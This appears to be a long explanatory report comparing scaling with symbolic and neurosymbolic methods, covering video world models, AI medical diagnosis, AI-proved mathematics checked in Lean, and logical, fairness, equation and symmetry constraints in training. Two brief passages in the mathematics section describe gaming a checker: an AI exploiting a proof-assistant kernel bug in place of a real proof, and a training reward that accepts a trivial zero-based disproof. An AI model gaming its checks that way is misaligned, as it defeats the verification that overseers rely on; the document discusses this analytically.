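Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, varied both model size and the amount of training data. They simulated simple videos of balls rolling at constant speed, colliding or falling, and trained models to continue each video from its first three frames. The models had between 22 million and 310 million parameters, and the training sets had between 30,000 and 3 million videos. For rolling balls, they also tried a model with 456 million parameters.

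Scaling up worked very well when the balls' sizes and speeds were within the range of the training videos. For rolling balls, the average error in speed fell from 0.022 for the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 for a large model with the most data. The measuring method alone produced an error of 0.010. Outside the training range, the same large model had an error of 0.427, about 36 times as high. More data and parameters brought no consistent improvement there. For example, a medium-sized model's errors were 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the data increased.

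Many of the failures looked like imitation of the nearest training example. One model had seen only fast balls, some rolling left and some rolling right. Given a slow ball rolling right, it sometimes made the ball reverse direction. Another model had seen only red balls and blue squares. When its first frames showed a blue ball, it turned the ball into a blue square. It made this kind of change in all 1,400 test cases.

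Results were more encouraging for new combinations of familiar objects. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object, such as jars and bars, and put four in each video, which allows 70 combinations. A 456-million-parameter model trained on six combinations produced physically implausible videos in 67% of tests on combinations it had not seen, compared with 10% after training on 60 combinations. A smaller model trained on the same 60 had a rate of 24%, so model size also helped. The 60-combination training set also contained ten times as many videos as the six-combination set, but Kang and colleagues conclude that the variety of videos matters more than their number.

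For the drug warning, a larger model might cope well with a patient who takes familiar drugs in a new combination, because its training records include each drug. If all those records came from adults, it might do badly with a newborn, who falls outside their range, even if the same law of drug clearance applied to newborns and adults.

Kang's models were tiny by commercial standards, and a model trained on a large share of all video encounters far fewer situations outside the range of its training data. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo 3 generated a basketball bouncing down stairs in accordance with gravity and the conservation of momentum. But the cause of such successes is uncertain. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model may make an apple fall because it represents the physics of the scene or merely because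 the prompt asked for a falling apple.

Scale has made the weakness much less visible in everyday scenes, but reviews from 2026 still find it in current systems. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that accompany physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* tested 25 models on videos of robots and found significant deficiencies in physical realism.

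### Medical diagnosis

Outside mathematics, some of the best evidence that general models can master a specialised field comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its system MAI-DxO, which it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The study tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Park (2026), in *Better than a Doctor*, a report for the Korean news site iNews24, the system diagnosed 83% correctly. General physicians diagnosed 22% correctly without reference materials and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On cases from American emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

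MAI-DxO is a procedure in which several copies of a language model act as a panel of doctors. They question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis, and the system weighs the likely value of each test against its cost. This guards against settling on the first plausible diagnosis. The procedure does not change the model's weights, and the medical knowledge still comes mainly from the model.

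Microsoft tried the procedure with models from several companies, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 did best. In *Microsoft Says Its AI Outperforms Doctors' Diagnosis in Complex Cases*, Sizov (2026) reports that the study's data show much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with a further gain from the procedure. Domain grounding in medicine has therefore improved as models have improved. It is unknown how much of this comes from size, because newer models are also better trained.

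The comparison with doctors has limits. Sizov notes that the study did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this hard. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that an earlier version of the system was right up to 85% of the time, more than four times as often as experienced physicians. But PYMNTS's *Microsoft Pushes Toward ‘Medical Superintelligence’ in Healthcare* reports that those physicians worked without colleagues or references. In the 2026 study, which allowed references, the system was right 2.3 times as often as the physicians. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that a simulation cannot show whether patients would fare better.

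One likely reason models can diagnose such cases but still give so many wrong answers on AA-Omniscience is that a diagnostic question comes with evidence. Symptoms, scans and blood tests narrow the possibilities, and MAI-DxO can request more information. By contrast, a model has to recall the heating value of coal coke from memory. A disease that is rare in the clinic may also be common in text, because doctors write papers about unusual cases. In Kandpal's terms, facts about a disease with 200 patients and 5,000 articles are not rare, but the correct dose of an old drug for one group of patients may be.

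High average scores can also hide poor performance on rare cases. In the invented example of three drug interactions, suppose 90% of doctors' questions concern aspirin, 9% concern fluconazole and 1% concern the rarely used drug. The small model answers 93.5% of the questions correctly and the larger one 99.0%. The larger model is better on every drug, but the rare drug, which doctors are least likely to know about, accounts for 94% of its errors, compared with 15% of the small model's.

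A study of real patients will provide a better test, and Microsoft has begun one with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Even a large study may include only a few patients with any given rare condition. If a system makes no mistakes in ten independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 independent cases without a mistake.

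## Did AI's success in mathematics come from scale or from symbolic tools?

A computer can check a mathematical proof on its own, whereas confirming a very low error rate in medicine takes thousands of patients. AI has advanced further in mathematics than in most other fields, and both sides of the argument about scale claim the credit. Advocates of scaling point to general-purpose language models that now settle famous conjectures. Advocates of symbolic methods reply that logical software helped train such models, was used alongside them, or made their results trustworthy.

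### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for the computer to verify every step. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. Taylor uses it mainly because its library, Mathlib, already contains a large body of verified mathematics.

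Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as an object of that type. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. In the drug example, suppose someone enters the pharmacists' rule as a function *r*, the fact that fluconazole inhibits CYP2C9 as *f*, and the fact that CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin as *g*. The expression *r*(*f*, *g*) is then a proof that fluconazole raises the level of warfarin. To check it, Lean confirms that *r* takes one fact of each kind, that both facts concern the same enzyme, and that the result is the statement being proved. If *g* were about a different enzyme, Lean would reject the proof.

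A small program called the kernel does this checking. Other parts of Lean search for proofs automatically, and mistakes in them can't let a false proof through because the kernel checks whatever they produce. But the kernel establishes only that a conclusion follows from the axioms, so it would accept the conclusion about warfarin even if the pharmacists' rule were false. Mathematicians largely agree on their axioms, but pharmacologists have no comparable set.

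A verified proof can also be a proof of the wrong statement. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2. A straightforward way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, and only a person who knows the theorem will notice the problem.

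The kernel may have bugs, and AI models became good at finding them in 2026. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a worry that an AI system might exploit such a bug instead of writing the proof, although he has not seen one do so without being asked. Lean's developers responded by adding more kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent if set theory is. De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under heavy human supervision. The kernel can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

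### Training, searching and checking

A symbolic tool such as Lean can have three roles in AI mathematics:

- **Reward in training.** The model attempts many problems, the tool accepts or rejects each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make accepted attempts more likely.
- **Partner in the search.** While working on a problem, the model proposes a step, and the tool works out its consequences or reports an error. The model then proposes another.
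- **Checker afterwards.** The model finishes a proof, and the tool confirms that it is correct.

A symbolic tool could explain how a system became able to find a proof if it provided rewards or helped with the search, but not if it only checked the proof afterwards. That check may still determine whether anyone believes the result.

A tool that gives rewards must check the right statement. If a developer asked a model in training to prove or disprove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the model could answer "*a*, *b* and *c* are all zero" and be rewarded for a worthless disproof.

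### From AlphaGeometry to Olympiad gold

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in January 2024, combines a language model with a symbolic solver to search for proofs. As Deng and Li describe it, the language model proposes an extra point or line, and the solver deduces what follows from it. For example, to prove that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles, the model might add the midpoint of the third side. The solver can then show that the two halves of the triangle are congruent, which makes the angles equal. On a set of 30 Olympiad problems, the system needed both parts to prove 25, while the solver alone proved 14.

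AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in July 2024, used Lean in training as well as in the search. It was trained by reinforcement learning on large numbers of problems written in Lean and was rewarded when Lean accepted a proof. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (Belova, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) attributes this result to combining language models with formal theorem proving. People first had to translate the competition problems into Lean.

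A year later, that translation was no longer necessary. In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google's Gemini each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Both read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI reported that its model had no tools. This resembles Sutton's Bitter Lesson, in that a general method overtook one built around a formal language. But the competition results don't show how the models were trained, and a model that writes in English may still have learned to reason partly from exercises that a program graded.

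### The results of 2026

#### The unit distance problem

The strongest case for general training is probably the unit distance problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows barely faster than *n*, as the number of pairs does for a suitably scaled square grid. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing sets of points with at least *n*^(1+*δ*) such pairs, for some fixed *δ* > 0. The model replaced the simple number system that corresponds to Erdős's grid with a series of more complicated ones from algebraic number theory.

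OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose reasoner, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. Its announcement mentions no proof assistant. Outside mathematicians checked the argument instead. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) report in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that the model produced it "in one shot", and they then simplified it. A separate Lean project, *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, verifies a different, weaker disproof.

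Timothy Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, is relieved that the model found a counterexample rather than a proof. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this counterexample, the hints might begin with "look for a counterexample" and "generalise the usual construction", and Gowers guesses that the whole list would be fairly short. A model with encyclopaedic knowledge and plenty of time could do well on problems that need few hints without matching mathematicians on problems that need many. But he bets that AI will soon solve problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

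#### The Jacobian conjecture

In July, Anthropic's model Claude Fable helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. It states that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The counterexample is a map on three numbers whose determinant is always −2, but no map can undo it because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0).

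Anyone with some patience can check this by hand. Finding the map is much harder, since as many as 1,329 coefficients in the determinant have to vanish. Terence Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to succeed. His blog post on What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), explains why the map works but not how Fable found it. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in another proof assistant, Isabelle, and note that Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement. The role of symbolic tools in finding the map is therefore unknown, and they were convenient but not necessary for checking it.

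#### OpenAI's October papers, matrix multiplication and quantum computing

OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, fewer than half of them with Lean code. By mid-November, three of the roughly 400 papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error. That is a low rate, but it counts only errors that people had found. Among the 290 theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found about 38 for which the code did not state the paper's main theorem. Most of the release's results came from a single prompt, according to *Quanta* reporting that Torres summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026). In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

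Lean also checked two major results in November. OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 operations. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) reports that the result has a formal proof in Lean. The start-up Physical Superintelligence used an Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that this proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have also understood it. A certificate shows that a proof is correct, but not how the system found it.

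#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, which limits how far the number of primes can differ from its expected value. In August, Claude tried to prove it and instead found a lesser result about the same function. Anthropic had that result formalised in Lean while two of its mathematicians examined the argument. On 20 November, one of them, Levent Alpöge, released a proof of the hypothesis itself, which he had found with Claude.

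This time Lean was indispensable. The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which had run past 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, several independent kernels had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that it proves Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis, which experts had vetted long before. Without a proof assistant, mathematicians might have needed years to decide whether to believe the result.

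Lean's part in finding the proof is less clear. In the passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and steered towards the right analogy, after which Claude made the decisive suggestions. He adds that they "also formalized the arguments". Writing 17 million lines that compile requires running Lean many times and fixing what it rejects, so searching and checking probably overlapped. The discovery was also less autonomous than the unit distance disproof, since an expert guided it for months.

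The proof's symbolic format made the result certain but not understandable, which complicates the usual contrast between opaque networks and readable symbols. Every line is explicit, and a program can identify the rule that justifies each step. But according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the argument from end to end.

### Three explanations and their predictions

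| Explanation | What it credits | Prediction for a field without a cheap checker |
|---|---|---|
| General training was enough | Large models, broad training and more computation | Progress continues, because skill at reasoning carries over |
| The systems are already hybrids | Solvers and checkers, in training or in use | Progress lags until someone builds such a tool for the field |
| Mathematics is special | Precise concepts and rules that people had already worked out | Models generalise poorly until people write down the field's concepts and rules |

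The unit distance disproof and the 2025 gold medals favour general training as the explanation, at least for how models search for proofs. They are weaker evidence for the effect of larger models and more training data. OpenAI tested how often its models solved the unit distance problem with different amounts of computation at the time of use, which can increase without making the model larger. Belova and Kansal's group cites a finding from the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest in abstract puzzles, that reasoning performance depends less and less on model size. To show that size was responsible, researchers would have to compare models of different sizes with the same training and the same amount of computation at the time of use.

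In 2018 Gary Marcus argued that deep learning had no natural way to handle hierarchical structure or algebra-like variables. He has since cited models that run computer code as vindication of neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls symbolic methods "already central" to the development of leading models. It counts solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers among these methods, whether models use them as tools or are trained with supervision from them, and gives AlphaProof as a prominent example.

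Part of this dispute is over what counts as "hybrid". Checking a proof afterwards shouldn't be enough, because a number theorist who verifies a paper in Lean would then be a hybrid system too. A more useful test is to take the tool away and see what the system can still do. AlphaGeometry could suggest extra lines but not produce proofs. The unit distance model would apparently lose nothing. Claude might still have found its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody could have confirmed it in a day. For tools used in training, the test would require retraining a leading model without them, which is expensive. A company's statement that it didn't train a model specifically for mathematics doesn't rule out automatically marked exercises in the model's general training. The hybrid explanation is therefore well supported for the systems of 2024 and for the checking of proofs in 2026, but hard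 to assess for the search that produced those proofs.

Belova and colleagues defend the third explanation. They argue that language models reason deeply only in domains such as mathematics and coding, where rigorous abstractions already exist, and generalise poorly elsewhere. They propose building such abstractions for other fields, as knowledge graphs, ontologies or formal logic, and using them to generate training material for small models. Writing in March 2026, they call the lack of abstractions only "a possible cause". Microsoft's results in medical diagnosis count against the broadest version of the claim, though a defender could reply that medicine also has abstractions, in its detailed vocabulary and thousands of textbooks.

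Success in mathematics can't show whether the checker or the abstractions matter more, because mathematics has both. Some other fields have only one. Law has well-defined concepts but no program that can tell whether a legal argument is sound. A forecast of tomorrow's weather can be checked within a day, even if the forecasting model uses no physics. If AI improved much faster at tasks with quick checks than at tasks with well-defined concepts, that would suggest the checker matters more. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, expects roughly this. He wrote after the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test".

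The drug warning is hard to test in that way. It can take weeks to learn whether a patient bleeds, bleeding has many possible causes, and no hospital can let a model learn by trying dangerous combinations. Someone could instead write the pharmacology down as rules and have a program check each recommendation against them. The checking would then be easy, but getting the rules right would be hard.

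Mathematicians face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In a recent computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked all of the most intricate ones. "Safe for this patient" would be harder to define than a finite group. Even if a program proved that a prescription broke none of a hospital's rules, the patient could still bleed because of an interaction that nobody had written down.

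## How can structured knowledge be built into training?

A rule set too incomplete to check every prescription can still help train a network, because the patient records supply some of what the rules leave out. Developers can put the knowledge in four places.

| Where the knowledge goes | What must exist beforehand | Weakness it mainly targets |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for breaking a logical rule | A rule about the network's outputs | Poor domain grounding or social bias, depending on the rule |
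| A penalty for violating an equation | The equation, at least in outline | Poor domain grounding |
| The design of the network | A regularity that always holds, such as a symmetry | Poor domain grounding |
| The training examples | A knowledge graph | Poor domain grounding |

All four leave most of what the network has learned in its weights, so they do little about opacity.

### Logical rules as a penalty

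Suppose the drug network has three outputs, which give separate probabilities that a patient's risk of bleeding is high, medium or low. Exactly one of the three should be true, but three separate outputs can easily contradict each other. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, convert rules of this kind into a penalty called semantic loss. They treat each output as an independent random draw that comes up "yes" with the stated probability. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the draws satisfy the rule:

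*L* = −log Σₓ Πᵢ *P*(*x*ᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination *x* of yes and no that satisfies the rule. *P*(*x*ᵢ) is *p*ᵢ if output *i* is "yes" in that combination, and 1 − *p*ᵢ if it is "no". With probabilities of 0.8 for high, 0.3 for medium and 0.1 for low, three combinations satisfy "exactly one":

| Combination | Probability |
|---|---|
| High only | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504 |
| Medium only | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054 |
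| Low only | 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014 |
| Total | 0.572 |

The loss is −log 0.572, or about 0.56. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.02 would reduce it to about 0.12. Reversing them to 0.02, 0.05 and 0.95 would give the same loss, even though the patient would then be in the opposite category, because the rule doesn't specify which category is right. The network still needs labelled records to learn that, so the training program minimises the ordinary loss plus *w* times the semantic loss, where *w* is a weight the developers choose.

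Because the penalty doesn't depend on the right answer, it also works on unlabelled data. Xu and colleagues tested this on pictures of handwritten digits, with the rule that each picture shows exactly one digit. With only 100 labelled pictures, accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. A simpler penalty that only rewarded confident predictions reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from encouraging confidence and not from the logic. When all the pictures were labelled, the rule made no difference.

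Harder rules give a better test. Xu and colleagues trained a small network to find the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing. The rule was that the chosen connections must form an unbroken path between the points.

| Share of test cases | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Output is a valid path | 7.0% | 69.9% |
| Output is the right path | 5.6% | 28.5% |

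The rule made the network five times as likely to find the right path. But the share of answers that were valid paths but not the shortest also rose, from about 1% to 41%. These mistakes may go unnoticed, whereas a broken path is obviously wrong. A drug network trained to obey pharmacological rules could likewise make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining ones could look plausible.

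The network still broke the rule in 30% of cases because the penalty only discourages violations. Training minimises a total, so a better fit to the labels can outweigh a broken rule. Even a network that obeys the rule on every training record may break it on a new patient, and nothing checks the output at that point. A larger *w* penalises violations more heavily in training but doesn't guarantee that the network will obey the rule.

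Semantic loss also rewards unjustified certainty. Suppose that exactly one of two drugs caused a bleed and each is equally likely to be responsible. The network should give each drug a probability of 0.5, but semantic loss treats the two as independent, so those probabilities satisfy "exactly one" only half of the time. The loss reaches zero only if the network gives one drug a probability of 1 and the other 0. A network can also satisfy a rule while its internal symbols have the wrong meanings. For complicated rules, computing the exact probability that the rule is satisfied can be very slow.

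### Fairness rules

A rule can also govern how a network treats different people. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-symbolic integration for fairness in AI*, added such rules to networks that predicted income, credit risk and reoffending. *Neurosymbolic AI and its Taxonomy* (2023) describes the rule as requiring that equivalent people get the same result whether or not they belong to a protected group. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez reported that the networks met standard measures of fairness without losing accuracy.

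They used Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that treats training data and rules alike as logical formulas to satisfy (*Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) sets out the method). Each statement has a degree of truth between 0 and 1. In the version that Heilmann, Manganini and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Counterfactual Fairness*, use, the logical words become arithmetic:

- "A and B" has the truth value *ab*.
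- "If A, then B" has the truth value 1 − *a* + *ab*.
- "For every person, A" has the average of A's truth values over all the people.

Training adjusts the weights to make all the formulas as true as possible. Two formulas require accuracy: the network should say "yes" for everyone whose recorded outcome is positive and "no" for everyone else. A third requires fairness:

for every person *x* and counterfactual version *x*′: *D*(*x*) ↔ *D*(*x*′)

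Here *D* is the network's decision, ↔ means "if and only if", and *x*′ is an estimate of what the person's record would be if their gender or race were different. For a woman applying to law school, the estimate changes both her recorded gender and the test scores that her gender may have influenced. Developers therefore need a diagram of which characteristics affect which others, and a second model to estimate the size of the effects.

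The table shows the results for Adult, a standard dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Disparity is the average squared difference between the prediction for a person and the prediction for a counterfactual version of that person with the other gender.

| Training | Accuracy | Disparity | Disparity in the worst subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rules only | 78.2% | 0.160 | 0.210 |
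| With one fairness rule for everyone | 75.8% | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| With a fairness rule for each subgroup | 81.2% | 0.055 | 0.084 |
| Counterfactual records as extra data, no rules | 82.5% | 0.074 | 0.113 |

The fairness rules reduced disparity by about 60% to 65%. However, an ordinary network trained on the counterfactual records as extra data achieved about four-fifths of the best reduction and was the most accurate of all the models. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the counterfactual records themselves, and less from the logical rule. The test also relies on counterfactuals estimated from a causal diagram, so if the diagram is wrong, the measured fairness is wrong too.

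Reducing one disparity can increase another. Heilmann and colleagues had a program look for further signs of unfairness and add a rule against each. In one run on the Adult dataset, three such rules reduced average disparity from 0.063 to 0.050 but raised the disparity in the worst subgroup from 0.073 to 0.139.

Converting logic into arithmetic can also change what a rule rewards. Suppose "if and only if" is converted as two "if" statements joined by "and". Equal predictions of 0.8 for a person and their counterfactual version then make the fairness rule 0.71 true, while unequal predictions of 0.95 and 0.75 make it 0.73 true, so the less fair pair scores higher. Heilmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the success of fairness rules depended heavily on such choices.

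A rule that two groups must get equal predictions doesn't determine what those predictions should be. In the earlier example, both groups of patients had a 12% risk of bleeding, but a network that matched the incomplete records predicted only 6% for those who need an interpreter. If a rule forces the two predictions to be equal, the best fit to the records is 9% for everyone, so the network now underestimates the risk for both groups.

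*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) offers a way to avoid this, with rules that describe how the data became biased. One rule might state that the hospital records only half of the bleeds in patients who need an interpreter. The network would then learn that a recorded rate of 6% means a true rate of 12%. In the paper's experiments, training on biased data with the right assumption about the bias improved both fairness and accuracy on unbiased labels. But to write such a rule, someone has to know how many bleeds the records miss.

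Networks can also satisfy a fairness rule in an undesirable way, by detecting people's race or gender and treating them differently because of it. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that this often happened in networks trained for demographic parity, which means giving positive results to each group at the same rate. The more strongly training enforced parity, the more accurately the researchers could read a person's group from the network's internal values. They argue that such treatment is likely to be unlawful in many situations in the United States. A hospital that looked only at the rate of warnings in each group would not notice this different treatment.

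Where a penalty is too weak, a fixed final step can enforce the rule. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) adds a layer that replaces a batch of predictions with the closest batch that satisfies the rule. If two equally large groups had average predictions of 12% and 6%, the layer would lower every prediction in the first group by three percentage points and raise every prediction in the second by three. This guarantees that the groups have equal averages within the batch, but the shared average is again 9%.

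Developers also have to choose a definition of fairness, and *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness* (Kestel and Kern, 2025) points out that common definitions conflict. If one group actually bleeds more often than another, an imperfect network can't have both equal error rates and equally reliable warnings in the two groups. Kestel and Kern think the main advantage of logical rules is that a developer can swap one definition for another and compare the results without designing a new training method. They found only four approaches that explicitly used neurosymbolic models to reduce bias, so the evidence for this advantage is still limited.

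### Equations as a penalty

In many fields, the available knowledge takes the form of equations. A physics-informed neural network has a loss that includes a penalty for violating one. For many drugs, the body removes a roughly constant fraction of what remains in the blood each hour:

d*C*/d*t* = −*kC*

Here *C* is the concentration of the drug, *t* is time and *k* is the fraction removed per hour. Suppose a network takes a time *t* and predicts the concentration *Ĉ*(*t*). Its loss could be

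(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Ĉ*(*t*ᵢ) − *c*ᵢ]² + (*λ*₁/*m*) Σⱼ [*Ĉ*′(*s*ⱼ) + *kĈ*(*s*ⱼ)]² + *λ*₂ [*Ĉ*(0) − *C*₀]²

- The data term compares the predictions with *n* blood tests, where *c*ᵢ is the concentration measured at time *t*ᵢ.
- The equation term checks the prediction at *m* other times, *s*ⱼ. *Ĉ*′ is the slope of the predicted curve. If the curve obeys the equation, the slope equals −*kĈ* and the bracket is zero.
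- The starting term compares the predicted concentration at time zero with the known value, *C*₀.
- *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ set how much the equation and the starting value count relative to the data.

Suppose *k* is 0.1 and, at some time, the network predicts a concentration of 5 milligrams per litre, falling by 0.3 an hour. According to the equation, it should be falling by 0.5. The bracket is −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2, and its square adds 0.04 to the sum. This check needs no blood sample, so the program can apply it at thousands of other times. An ordinary network could fit almost any curve between three measurements, but the equation term rules out most of those curves.

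A formula solves this equation exactly, so no network is needed, but the method is useful for equations without a convenient solution. Velasquez and colleagues give climate modelling and the deformation of materials as examples of fields that build such equations into learning.

The equation has to be at least close to right. Fluconazole slows the removal of warfarin, so a network trained with the usual *k* would underestimate the warfarin concentration in patients who take both. One remedy is to keep the form of the equation but have a small network estimate the uncertain part, here *k*, from the patient's other drugs. Velasquez and colleagues describe a system of this type that learned how a material deforms from a single video and then predicted how new shapes would behave, which competing purely neural methods could not do.

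They also describe a model that predicts the motion of an off-road vehicle, using neural networks to estimate physical quantities and explicit equations to enforce the conservation laws. It matched the best existing model with 1% of the training data, 0.1% of the training time and 96.9% fewer parameters. With further training, it did 46% better. Both systems give the equations a fixed role in the model, which is a stronger use of knowledge than a penalty. The results show that correct equations can help, but they don't measure how much of the gain a penalty alone would achieve.

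A physics-informed network starts with the physical law, whereas the networks in the orbit experiments had to learn it. Such a network can be well grounded in a field whose laws people already know, but that grounding isn't guaranteed for the parts of the field that the equations leave out.

### Structure in the network's design

Developers can also design a network so that it can't break a rule, whatever its weights. The risk from a patient's nine drugs doesn't depend on the order they're listed in, and there are 362,880 possible orders. A network that processes each drug separately and adds up the results gives the same answer for every order. A language model that reads the list as text has to learn from examples that order doesn't matter.

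A regularity built into a network has to hold in the data. For example, the order in which a patient started the drugs may well matter, so a network that ignores the order of its inputs would need the starting dates as separate information.

A knowledge graph can also determine a network's structure. *Beyond Scaleup* (Yao, Zhang et al., 2024) describes a method for predicting interactions between new and existing drugs. The method extracts the paths that connect two drugs in a biomedical graph, and a neural network learns which kinds of path indicate an interaction. Patient records would contain almost no evidence about a drug licensed last month, but if laboratory tests have shown that it inhibits CYP2C9, the graph would already connect it to warfarin through that enzyme. Yao and colleagues report that the method predicts interactions better than traditional methods.

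This is the only design here that also reduces opacity, because the software can show the doctor the paths behind a prediction. The software still learns from data how much each path matters, and it will miss an interaction if the graph lacks the necessary links.

The most thoroughly tested kind of built-in structure is symmetry. If someone rotates a molecule, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network *f* is equivariant if its output changes in step with its input in this way:

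*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*)

Here *x* is the molecule and *g* is any rotation. An ordinary network has to learn this rule from examples, and may predict slightly different energies for the same molecule in two orientations. Two simpler methods can help it learn the rule. Data augmentation trains it on randomly rotated copies, and a symmetry penalty adds its errors on rotated copies to the loss. Only an equivariant design makes the rule hold exactly.

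### Does the advantage of symmetry survive scale?

Sutton's Bitter Lesson implies that built-in symmetry should help small models and become unnecessary, or even a handicap, as computation grows. Researchers can test this by fitting scaling laws to networks with and without built-in symmetry. If the error falls as *FC*^(−*γ*), where *C* is the computation used in training, a better design could reduce *F*, which divides the error by the same factor at every scale, or increase *γ*, which gives an advantage that grows with computation. For instance, if two networks start with equal errors and have exponents of 0.2 and 0.3, then 1,000 times as much computation divides their errors by about 4 and 8, respectively.

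Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage grows with scale. They trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. One network had no built-in rotational symmetry, and three others represented it in increasing detail or in different ways. The networks with built-in symmetry had larger scaling exponents, and those with more detailed geometric representations had the largest. The exponent also rose when the researchers increased only the geometric detail within a single design, which is stronger evidence than a comparison between designs that differ in several respects.

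Adding a symmetry penalty did not seem to provide the benefits of an equivariant design. Averaging the ordinary network's predictions over several rotations reduced its errors by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that developers should not leave a model to learn basic symmetries on its own, especially at large scale. This conclusion is nearly the opposite of the usual reading of the Bitter Lesson.

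*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) found that an equivariant transformer outperformed a standard one by a similar factor at every level of computation, over a thousandfold range. The models predicted how solid objects move and collide, using 400,000 simulated scenes. The equivariant transformer also learned more from a small dataset, but data augmentation closed that gap if the standard transformer could train on the same scenes enough times.

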